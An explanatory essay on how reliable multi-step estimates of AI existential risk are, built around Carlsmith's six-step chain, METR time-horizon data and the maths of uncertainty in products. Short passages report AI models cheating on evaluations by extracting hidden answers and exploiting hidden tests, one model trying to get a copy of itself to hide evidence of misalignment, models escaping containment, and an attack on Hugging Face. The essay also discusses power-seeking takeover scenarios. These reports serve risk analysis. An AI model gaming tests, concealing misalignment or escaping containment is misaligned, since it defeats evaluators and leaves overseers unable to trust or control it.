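# Whether data behind some steps makes a multi-step risk estimate more reliable when the other steps are opinion

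## The question, and an estimate built from six steps

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects in some other way. People who study this risk often estimate its probability. They have no past cases to count, so some of them split the path to catastrophe into steps, give each step a probability, and multiply the probabilities to get a single figure, such as 5% by 2070.

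The steps in such a calculation usually differ in how much data supports them. To estimate whether powerful AI systems will exist by a certain year, researchers can use decades of measurements of computing power and of what programs can do with it. They have mostly arguments about whether those systems would go on to take control away from humanity. The product therefore usually mixes *data-based steps*, whose values come mainly from observed frequencies or measured trends, with *opinion steps*, whose values are somebody's judgement. Whether the data-based steps make the whole estimate more reliable depends on how the multiplication works, which steps have the data, and what one wants from a "more reliable" number.

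### Multiplying conditional probabilities

A conditional probability is the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. Mathematicians write P(B | A) for the probability of B given A.

Take a commuter who changes trains. Over 100 journeys her first train runs late 30 times, and on 15 of those 30 days she misses her connection. The probability of a late train is therefore 30%, and the probability of a missed connection *given* a late train is 15 out of 30, or 50%. The probability that both happen on the same day is

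0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15.

This is the chain rule in its smallest form: P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A). For a longer series of events it becomes

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(Aₙ | A₁ and … and Aₙ₋₁).

Each factor is the probability of one step, assuming all the earlier steps have happened. The rule for multiplying these factors follows from the definition of conditional probability, and nobody in the AI debate disputes it. The problems all come from the numbers people put into it.

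Suppose the commuter also misses her connection on 5 of the 70 days when the first train is punctual, because of the crowd on the stairs. She then misses it on 20 days out of 100. Multiplying 30% by this overall 20% would give 6%, less than half the right answer, because a late train makes a missed connection much more likely. The second factor has to be the conditional probability, the chance that she misses the connection when the first train is late. The resulting 15% is only part of her total risk of missing the connection, because it leaves out the 5 days in 100 when she misses it after a punctual train.

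A *chain estimate* is the product of the probabilities of successive events, each conditional on the events before it. Each of these conditional probabilities is a *step*.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) gives an unusually explicit multi-step estimate of AI risk. He first made the paper public in April 2021, while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He worries about misaligned AI systems, which behave in ways their designers did not intend because something is wrong with their objectives. Such a system might seek power over people because it helps the system reach its objectives, whatever they are, and might then resist anyone who tried to stop it.

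He restricts the argument to what he calls APS systems, which have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means outperforming the best humans at tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, hacking, political strategy or persuasion. Agentic planning means making and carrying out plans in pursuit of objectives. Strategic awareness means having models of the world accurate enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over humans. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, makes plans but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the game.

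Carlsmith's argument has six premises, and he gives each a probability assuming the earlier ones are true. The table below shows his values, and the last column is calculated from them.

| Step | Claim | Value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | By 2070 it becomes possible and financially feasible to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
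| Alignment difficulty | APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in ways that together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| Disempowerment | This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
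| Catastrophe | That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. His reasons for the individual values are mostly short. He gives incentives 80% because planning and strategic awareness seem useful for many tasks; the other 20% mainly covers the chance that collections of specialised systems will do the work instead. He finds alignment difficulty hard to think about. A system could pretend to be better aligned than it is, but developers will be watching for that, and ordinary testing should expose many of the other problems. He gives high-impact failures 65%, and no more, because he expects warning shots first and because almost everyone has a motive to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. He gives disempowerment 40% because a trillion dollars of damage, about six Hurricane Katrinas, is still far from humanity losing control permanently.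 He says he hasn't thought very much about whether disempowerment would be a catastrophe.

He also calls the numbers "subjective, unstable" and wants readers to hold them very lightly. He warns that people may struggle to imagine having learned that the earlier steps came true, and so may treat the steps as less connected than they are. This is the same mistake as using the commuter's 20% instead of her 50%. He treats the product as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises holding. For example, someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add "a percentage point or two" for such cases, and he calls that adjustment especially unprincipled.

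In May 2022 he wrote in a note added to the report that his overall figure was now above 10%. The note gives no new values for the six steps, so it does not show where the increase came from. He has since written *Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI (shorter version)* for an essay collection from Oxford University Press. More recently, Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, gave a double-digit probability that the technology AI companies are building destroys humanity's entire future. That figure is hard to compare with the original 5% because it has no end date, does not go through the six steps, and is not obviously restricted to the same route to disaster.

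Other people still build their estimates as chains. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, a 2026 forum post, multiplies the probabilities of eleven claims to get 42.2% (P(doom) is slang for one's personal probability of an AI catastrophe). It then gives 60% weight to the much lower median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting competitions, which brings the estimate down to 17.42%. The post describes the 60% as largely arbitrary. Since that weighting cut the original figure by more than half, the two decimal places are hard to take seriously.

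### Three grounds for a probability

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor name three ways a forecaster can try to justify a number like 65% or 40% to a sceptic.

A forecaster can support a probability inductively, by pointing to past observations of similar cases. For example, an insurer prices a driver's risk from the accident records of comparable drivers, known as a reference class. There is always some choice about which drivers to include, but for car accidents it might change the estimate by only 20% or so, which insurers can tolerate.

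Another is deductive, where the forecaster has a model of the world good enough to calculate from. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is a Sherlock Holmes story in which Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect that night at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is going through six plaster busts one at a time in search of a hidden jewel. Real cases are rarely this tidy, but estimates of asteroid risk come close by combining both methods. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, know how frequency falls as size rises, and can extrapolate to large impacts that nobody has seen. They then use physics to work out the threshold for a global catastrophe.

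Without a reference class or a tested theory, a probability estimate is subjective and rests on the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of AI catastrophe can only be of this kind. Animal extinctions and the industrial revolution are too unlike an AI catastrophe to serve as reference classes, and no theory of technology and government compares with the physics of asteroids.

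Their verdict concerns the forecast as a whole. Somebody who goes through Carlsmith's chain one step at a time gets a more uneven picture.

The timelines step has the best claim to be based on data, but it still involves a good deal of judgement. Carlsmith cites a model by his colleague Ajeya Cotra that uses the human brain as an anchor, extrapolates from measured trends in machine learning, and gives more than 65% to transformative AI by 2070. The other items he cites are opinions. Forecasters on the public platform Metaculus gave 54% to human–machine parity by 2040. Experts surveyed in 2017 gave more than 30% or more than 50%, depending on the wording, to machines doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2066, yet only 3% or 10% to the full automation of labour by the same year. These answers are hard to reconcile, and Carlsmith thinks the survey's specific numbers deserve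 little weight. His own 65% is a personal forecast that draws on all of this. Narayanan and Kapoor object that the assumptions about the brain in models like Cotra's are far shakier than anything in asteroid modelling.

The estimate for the incentives step could draw on a record of what companies build and what customers pay for. In 2021 that record counted mildly against the step, as Carlsmith acknowledged, because the AI systems of the day lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. By 2026 the record had changed. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* reports a massive increase since mid-2025 in the quality and uses of AI agents, systems that pursue tasks with some independence. Such observations are clearly relevant to the step, but a count of products can't be converted into its 80% estimate.

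The evidence fits the step on alignment difficulty less well. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) organizes evidence under claims that are close to Carlsmith's premises but not identical to them. The closest claim to this step is that some capable AI systems will develop goals misaligned with human ones. Experiments can provide evidence about that claim, but Carlsmith's step says that safe systems are *much harder* to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy. Even frequent findings of misaligned goals could leave that comparison unsettled. Some researchers have instead tried to support the step deductively, using theorems about when agents have reason to seek power. Critics reply that the theorems don't establish all that the argument requires.

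High-impact failures are an in-between case, because small failures can now be counted. The 2026 forum post mentions AI models that broke out of the closed environments meant to contain them, and an attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. These are roughly the kind of warning shots Carlsmith expected, but his threshold is a trillion dollars of damage. Astronomers can use small impacts to estimate how often large ones happen because they know how size and frequency relate. Nobody has established a similar relation between AI break-ins and trillion-dollar damage.

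The estimate for the disempowerment step rests on judgement alone, because disempowerment has never happened, even on a small scale. The catastrophe step concerns how bad permanent loss of human control would be for the value of the future. That is at least partly a moral question, so more measurement would not settle it.

### Four things "more reliable" can mean

Suppose good data support the estimate for timelines, but the estimates for alignment difficulty and disempowerment rest on little more than opinion. Is the final 5% more reliable than it would be if all six values were opinion? People who ask this may mean quite different things.

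People who want a more reliable estimate may want a narrower *spread*, the distance between its lowest and highest plausible values. When Carlsmith put low-end and high-end values into his six steps, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, a factor of forty. If measurements fixed the probability for the timelines step at exactly 65%, how much smaller would that factor be?

Or they may want *accuracy*, which a narrow spread does not guarantee. A forecaster who is certain of six wrong values has no spread at all. Probabilities are accurate when, over many forecasts, events given a 5% chance happen about one time in twenty. The question is then whether chain estimates with data in one step are more accurate than chains of pure opinion, or than a single overall guess. We can't check this for existential catastrophe, because there is no run of cases. Even if there were, checking would be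 slow for small risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who knows every true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. By their calculation, under a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

*Agreement* among forecasters is a separate matter, and their estimates differ widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, described by Narayanan and Kapoor, the middle half of the AI experts put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, with a median of 3%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Multi-step estimates differ too. In the discussion of *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Ben Garfinkel noted that his own values for the steps implied a risk of 0.4%, which surprised him. If forecasters looked at the same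 trend data and agreed on a value for timelines, would their final estimates move closer together, or do they disagree mainly about other steps? Even if they agreed, they could still be wrong, since they might all share a bias.

Finally, someone may want a justification that a sceptic has to accept, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor care about most. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they cannot reasonably reject, and that a forecaster's hunch is not such a reason, even if it happens to be correct. They also hold that any forecast which allows for errors in its own model must end as a guess. Carlsmith recalls that the team behind his report similarly wanted a thoughtful outsider who did not trust them to be able to either come round to their view or show them where it went wrong. A six-step chain helps the outsider show where it went wrong, because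 she can point to the exact number she rejects. But if she accepts the data on timelines and the arithmetic, and still thinks the 40% for alignment difficulty is somebody's hunch, does she have any more reason to accept the 5% than she had before she saw the data?

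## What it means for a step to rest on data

A forecaster who uses past records has to choose a reference class, meaning a set of past events that resemble the one being forecast. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* grants that the lack of a reference class for AI catastrophe is "a matter of degree, not kind", and uses an example from the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock. In 2015 no country had left the euro, so a Greek exit looked unique. A forecaster could still have counted failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements, or forced currency conversions, but had no rule for choosing among them.

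A data-based step always has some opinion in it. To support Carlsmith's timelines step, for example, a forecaster measures what AI systems can do now and extrapolates to a later year. She then needs a *bridging judgement*, which links the measurements to the event the step is about. Here that event is the arrival of Carlsmith's APS systems, which nobody measures directly.

### Measuring tasks in human hours

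In 2021 Carlsmith relied on a model built around the human brain. Forecasters now have a series of more direct measurements from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model is expected to complete half the time.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each AI model on the same tasks, usually six times per task, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

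p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours, and b determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% horizon. It is a unit of difficulty. A model with a two-hour horizon doesn't work unattended for two hours, and in fact usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person. Nor does it have an even chance on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

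Even steps that rest on data can involve judgement. The task set that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed humans on only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. The choice of tasks also affects the results. When METR moved from its old set to this one, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although the models had not changed.

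These problems get worse as the models get better. In March, METR (2026) described a modelling mistake and said that correcting it had lowered the time horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, but Lee (2026) pointed out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had little evidence of the limits of the model's ability.

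In June METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

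The highest of these figures is at least 24 times the lowest. A 24-fold increase would take over a year at the fastest growth rate in METR's January table and about two and a half years at the slowest. METR called none of the three numbers robust. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, but it based that conclusion on other test scores, supplied by OpenAI, and on the long-term trend. Using Sol's result to confirm the trend would therefore be circular reasoning.

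### Choosing which part of the past to extend

The horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so METR summarises the trend by its doubling time. The January table gives quite different doubling times for different starting years. The last two columns below are simple arithmetic on METR's figures, not a forecast METR published. They start from the 320-minute horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and show when the horizon would reach a working year of 2,000 hours, about 8.6 doublings later.

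| Models included | Doubling time | Time to a working year | Date reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 4.6 years | Mid-2030 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 3.1 years | End of 2028 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 2.1 years | End of 2027 |

The longest series has the most data, but METR had to take the results for the oldest models from its earlier set of tasks. The shortest series is the most relevant if progress has sped up, but if it hasn't, a few noisy results can skew it more than the others. A forecaster can't choose between the series from the measurements alone, and also needs a view about why the horizons are growing.

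Over short periods the method has done reasonably well. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who built the brain-based model and later joined METR, forecast the longest horizon at the end of the year. The older trend implied a little under 20 hours. She raised that to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Cotra (2026) explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that within two months her forecast felt much too low, because Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

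*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest update, was published on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a human about one work week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 110 days. METR has added new and longer tasks, so the comparison with Cotra's forecast is loose. Still, if a work week means 40 hours, her median was too low by a factor of less than two. That is a decent result for something growing this fast, and much better than anyone can show for the later steps.

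A longer extrapolation needs a reason to think growth will continue at the same rate. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic looking at whether AI was speeding up its own development. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports the main finding from November, which was that scores on Anthropic's index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

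If AI systems are already accelerating AI research, an extrapolation at the old rate will be too slow. But Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also lists METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Growth between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive than it is. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, saying it could help competitors. A step based on this data may therefore give a sceptic little to check, because outsiders have to trust METR's reading of numbers they can't see.

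How much the choice of doubling time matters depends on the deadline. For a 2029 forecast, the first and last rows of the table give opposite answers. But in every row, the horizon reaches a working year at least 39 years before Carlsmith's 2070 deadline, so the choice hardly matters for his step. The reasons to doubt his 65% are instead that the trend may break, or that a long horizon on METR's tasks may be a poor guide to the systems he was writing about.

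In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal gives an example of a trend extended too far. Researchers had compiled more than 13,000 terrorist attacks over 50 years and found a regular relation between the number of deaths and the frequency of attacks. Extending that relation to the whole human population gives a probability of extinction by terrorism of three in a billion over the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking the number seriously. The relation held over three orders of magnitude, the calculation extends it over another seven, and its slope had varied a good deal even within the 50 years. METR's trend needs less extrapolation, since going from 320 minutes to 2,000 hours is a factor of 375, or less than three orders of magnitude, but it rests on only a few years of data.

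### From software tasks to powerful systems

Suppose the horizon does reach a working year. Would the systems that Carlsmith described then exist?

METR warns against reading too much into the number. Its professionals start each task without background knowledge, like a new hire, so someone who knows the project might finish an eight-hour task much faster. The professionals are skilled, with about five years of experience on average, but Carlsmith's standard was the *best* humans. METR also expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Its tasks have clear instructions and a program that marks the answer, unlike political strategy or persuasion, which are both on Carlsmith's list. Planning is probably the best-covered part of his definition, since debugging a complex system for many hours is hard without it. No task directly tests whether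 a system understands what it could do with power over people.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that, because of these differences, we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace most knowledge workers or threaten humanity. He quotes METR's own list of ways its original tasks were easier than real work: no other agents to cooperate or compete with, few limits on resources, and few tasks in which a mistake does lasting harm. His worry has precedent. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* notes that by 2018 language models had beaten humans on a test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most tasks.

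Part of the gap between METR's tasks and real work can be measured, so "almost nothing" goes too far. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives estimated success rates for agents on the company's own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate also differed by type of work, at 79% for tasks that involved monitoring a training run and 25% for tasks that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

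On OpenAI's real work, agents had almost even odds of completing tasks of two to four hours, while the best models had reached even odds at about 40 hours on METR's tasks. The comparison is rough because the two organisations chose their tasks differently and may not have tested the same models. Taken at face value, it means that the horizon measured on METR's tasks is at least ten times too long for this kind of work.

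Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses figures from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that extrapolations of METR's trend are badly misleading. How much this changes a forecast depends on whether the ratio between the benchmark horizon and the real-work horizon stays constant. If it does, a tenfold gap is about 3.3 doublings, so at 110 days per doubling real work lags the benchmark by about a year, which is trivial for a 2070 deadline. But Naam also argues that the gap is growing. He finds that at an 80% success rate OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations implied. If that continues, the lag will keep growing, and the benchmark could reach a working year long before real research does. Four months of data from one company can't establish whether the ratio is constant, but that is the right thing to measure.

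METR's November update points to the same weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests in which success depended on judgement. In one, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none useful. In the other, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than humans.

Better measurements can reduce the bridging judgement, but some of it will remain. A forecaster can now say roughly how METR's tasks compare with research inside an AI company, but has no similar comparison between that research and winning a political struggle.

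### AI 2027 and the judged gaps

The bridging judgements in one well-known forecast were explicit enough for others to criticise in detail. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems soon take over AI research. Nikola Jurkovic, Eli Lifland and others wrote an accompanying timelines model to estimate when a company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that could do the work of its best programmers faster and more cheaply.

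In one version of the model, the forecasters extended METR's trend. In the other, they started from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems that METR also uses, and used data to estimate when AI systems would reach the top scores. They then listed ways such a system might still fall short of a superhuman coder, such as failing on longer projects, on larger bodies of code, or when it had no score to measure its progress. For each gap they judged how long it would take to close, and they added these times, which were mostly opinion, to the date from the benchmark.

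In June 2025 titotal published a long critique. A central complaint was about the shape of the curve. With ordinary exponential growth every doubling takes the same time, but the forecasters gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time T, then all the doublings together, infinitely many of them, take

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 10T.

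With a first doubling of six months, the horizon becomes infinite after five years whether it starts at one minute or one hour, because the starting value doesn't appear in the formula. A forecaster who adopts this curve has more or less chosen the date already, so METR's careful measurement of the current horizon adds very little.

Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but he defended the accelerating curve. He argued that a system able to do everything a human can do would have no upper limit on its horizon, so at some point the curve has to rise faster than an exponential. This argument is reasonable, but it doesn't establish when the bend begins or how sharp it is. METR had tried fitting a hyperbolic curve, which also reaches infinity at a finite date, to models released up to March 2025, but an exponential fitted much better. The shorter doubling times since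 then give the forecasters some support.

In December 2025 the group replaced its earlier model with the AI Futures Model, which put the full automation of coding about three years later. The group said the delay came mostly from lower estimates of how much AI would speed up research before that point. By November 2026 its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had returned to an earlier date. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as expecting an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle in which AI systems improve AI systems, in 2027 "after all". Forecasters should revise their forecasts, but the three-year delay came mainly from a change of opinion, in a model that many readers would have called data-driven.

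### Data from before the condition holds

Every step in Carlsmith's chain after the first, timelines, depends on earlier steps. This creates a problem that more precise measurement can't remove.

Let A be the event that all the earlier steps have happened, and B the next step. The multi-step estimate requires P(B | A), but A hasn't happened yet, so all existing observations come from a world without it. At best, they provide P(B | not A).

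The commuter with two trains would have the same problem if she had kept a diary only on the 70 days when her first train was on time. She missed her connection on five of those days, or 7%, but she needs the rate for days when the first train is late, which is 50%. Recording another thousand on-time days would make the 7% estimate more precise, but it still wouldn't measure the rate she needs.

Nate Silver made a related mistake in 2015, which titotal also discusses. He gave Donald Trump a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages on the way to the Republican nomination, which multiplies out to about 2%, but Trump won. Silver probably didn't account for how the stages depend on each other. A candidate who has survived the early contests is stronger than he looked before the first debate, and Silver should have estimated the later probabilities for that stronger candidate.

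The condition matters more for some steps than for others. Today's records may carry over fairly well for the incentives step. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. They seem unlikely to value more capable agents less, though they might still prefer specialised tools to systems with broad strategic awareness.

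For alignment difficulty, a falling rate of detected misbehaviour could mean that alignment is getting easier or that the measurements have stopped working. Anyone who extends the trend has to assume the first. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. But METR said it might become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because those models might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

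The agent incidents of 2026, such as the attack on Hugging Face, should probably lead a reasonable forecaster to raise her estimate for high-impact failures at least somewhat. But to turn the incidents into a conditional probability, she would need to know how often small failures grow into trillion-dollar ones, how many opportunities for such failures there had been, and whether the record applies to much more capable systems. People also respond to incidents. At OpenAI, the documented effort on safety and alignment research rose by 77% between January and September, and it grew faster after the company began responding to the Hugging Face attack. The frequency of past incidents will overstate the danger from later systems if such work succeeds, and understate it if the systems outpace the work.

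## How uncertainty passes through a product of probabilities

A forecaster who multiplies the probabilities of six steps is usually unsure about each one. She might give the alignment difficulty step 40% but think that a few more months of study could move her to 25% or 65%. Kantor (2019) calls this "uncertainty about uncertainty" in *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation*, a proposal for collecting experts' estimates of terrorism risk. In practice, this uncertainty is how far her estimate would probably move if the evidence got better.

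The spread of the product depends on how the errors in the steps combine. An error here is the gap between the forecaster's value and the value that much better evidence would support. Errors can be independent even when the events are not. The commuter is much more likely to miss her connection when her first train is late, and her conditional 50% already accounts for this. Her 30% and her 50% could still both be wrong in the same direction. There is no reason to expect that if she counted carefully from a diary, but if she guessed both numbers after a terrible morning, both are probably too high.

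### Adding the logarithms

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so for a chain of six steps

ln P = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p₆.

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the distance from 5% to 10% equals the distance from 10% to 20%. This suits a chain estimate, because doubling the probability of any step doubles the result.

Statisticians usually measure spread by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, or by its square root, the standard deviation. Let x and y be the errors in the logs of two steps. The error in the sum is x + y, and

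(x + y)² = x² + y² + 2xy.

Now take the average of each term. The averages of x² and y² are the two variances. If the errors are independent, the positive and negative values of xy cancel on average and the last term disappears. The variances therefore add, and the same is true for longer chains:

Var(ln P) = σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σₙ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the log of a step, or its log SD for short.

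In an invented but not extreme example, six steps each have a log SD of 0.5. That is a factor of about 1.65, so a step at 40% would typically lie between 24% and 66%. The log variance of the product is 6 × 0.25 = 1.5, so its log SD is √1.5, or 1.22. This is well below 3.0, the sum of the six SDs, because some steps will be too high while others are too low.

If researchers then measure one of the six steps perfectly, the variance falls to 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 and the log SD falls by 9%, to 1.12.

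The rule adds the squares of the log SDs, so a wide step adds much more variance than a narrow one. If one step has a log SD of 1.5 and the other five stay at 0.5, the variance is 2.25 + 1.25 = 3.5, and the wide step contributes 64% of it. The table shows the effect of perfect measurement in each case. Its last column gives the ratio of the product's 95th percentile to its 5th, assuming the logs follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve.

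| Chain | Log SD of the product | 95th percentile ÷ 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Six steps at 0.5 | 1.22 | 56 |
| The same chain after perfect measurement of one step | 1.12 | 40 |
| One step at 1.5 and five at 0.5 | 1.87 | 471 |
| The same chain after perfect measurement of the five narrow steps | 1.50 | 139 |
| The same chain after perfect measurement of the wide step | 1.12 | 40 |

Removing all uncertainty from the wide step alone lowers the log SD of the product by 40%, compared with 20% for doing the same to all five narrow steps.

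### Goodman's exact formula

The same question has an exact answer in ordinary probabilities, without logarithms. The statistician Leo Goodman published it for two independent factors in 1960, and Goodman (1961), in *A Note on the Exact Variance of Products*, extended it to any number. Let G be the squared relative error of a quantity, meaning its variance divided by the square of its mean. Then

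1 + G(product) = (1 + G₁) × (1 + G₂) × … × (1 + Gₙ).

The proof is short. A variance equals the average of the squares minus the square of the average. Dividing by the square of the average shows that 1 + G is simply

(average of the squares) ÷ (square of the average).

When quantities are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages, and the same holds for their squares. The numerator and denominator of the fraction therefore both multiply, so 1 + G for the product is the product of the 1 + G values for the factors. *On the Exact Covariance of Products of Random Variables* (Bohrnstedt and Goldberger, 1969) shows that, for two factors, the formula also holds under a weaker condition than full independence, namely that learning the value of one changes neither the mean nor the variance of the other.

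A two-step example confirms the formula. Suppose each step is equally likely to be 40% or 60%. Each has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points, so G is 0.1² ÷ 0.5² = 0.04. By the formula, 1 + G for the product is 1.04² = 1.0816, so the product's relative error is √0.0816, or 28.6%. The product's mean is 25%, which makes its standard deviation 7.1 points. The four possible products are 16%, 24%, 24% and 36%, and calculating their standard deviation directly also gives 7.1 points.

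A common shortcut is to add the values of G, which here gives 0.08. Goodman showed that this always understates the variance when the factors are independent, because it leaves out the terms in which the Gs are multiplied together. Those terms make little difference in the small example but a large one when the steps have wide uncertainty.

The formulas for logs and for ordinary probabilities agree exactly when each factor is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a normal curve. Idaho National Laboratory's *Distributions*, a reference page for engineers who estimate equipment failures, gives the mean and variance of a lognormal quantity. Dividing the variance by the squared mean gives G = exp(σ²) − 1, so multiplying the 1 + G terms in Goodman's formula is the same as adding the log variances, σ². Goodman notes that the formula had already appeared in a 1952 paper by Shellard on roughly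 lognormal products.

A step with a log SD of 0.5 has a squared relative error, G, of 0.284. Adding G for six such steps gives 1.70, but the exact figure for their product is 3.48, so simple addition leaves out about half of the variance. The exact relative error of the product is √3.48, or 187% of the mean. Measuring one step perfectly lowers it to 158%.

That is a fall of 15%. The same improvement is a 9% fall in the chain's log SD and a 30% fall in the ratio in the table, from 56 to 40. Anyone who claims that better data reduced an estimate's uncertainty by a certain percentage should therefore name the scale. If the median is 5%, the 90% range narrows from between 0.7% and 37% to between 0.8% and 31%.

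### Errors with a common source

This all assumes independent errors, which is optimistic when one person has judged most of the steps. A forecaster who thinks AI companies are careless will probably give high values to alignment difficulty, high-impact failures and disempowerment. If she is wrong about the companies, all three values are likely to be too high.

The term 2xy then averages 2ρσ₁σ₂ instead of zero, where ρ is the correlation between the two errors and runs from −1 to 1. Six steps form 15 pairs. With a log SD of 0.5 for every step and a correlation of 0.5 for every pair, each pair adds 0.25 to the variance. The steps contribute 1.5 and the pairs 3.75, so the total variance is 5.25 and the log SD is 2.29, compared with 1.22 for independent errors. Correlation also shifts the average of the product.

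Correlations can also be negative. Kantor points out that experts may put their uncertainty in different parts of a formula and still reach similar conclusions. One sceptic about AI catastrophe might give a low value to alignment difficulty and a high one to disempowerment, while another does the reverse. Their final estimates would differ less than their estimates for each step. With a correlation of −0.1 between every pair of steps, the log SD of the six-step product falls to 0.87.

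These correlations matter for Carlsmith's range of about 0.1% to about 40%. He got the low end by multiplying six low values, which gives a realistic low end only if the errors all go in the same direction. If each low value has a 5% chance of being too high and the errors are independent, the chance that all six are too high is one in 64 million.

If the six ranges were equally wide on the log scale and the errors were independent, a range for the product at the same level of confidence would span a factor of about 11.5 instead of 400. Knowing one of the six probabilities exactly would then reduce the factor from 11.5 to 9.3. If the errors were perfectly correlated, it would reduce the factor from 400 to 147. Carlsmith's ranges may not be equally wide, but the example shows how much of the apparent spread can come from an unstated assumption about correlation.

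When a forecaster's errors tend to go together, a good measurement of one step can also improve her estimates of the others. In the chain with correlations of 0.5, perfect measurement of one step lowers the log SD from 2.29 to 1.94 if she leaves her other values alone. But if her old guess for the measured step was much too high, she should lower the other values as well. Making this adjustment properly would reduce the log SD to 1.48, 35% below the original 2.29, if the logs are normally distributed.

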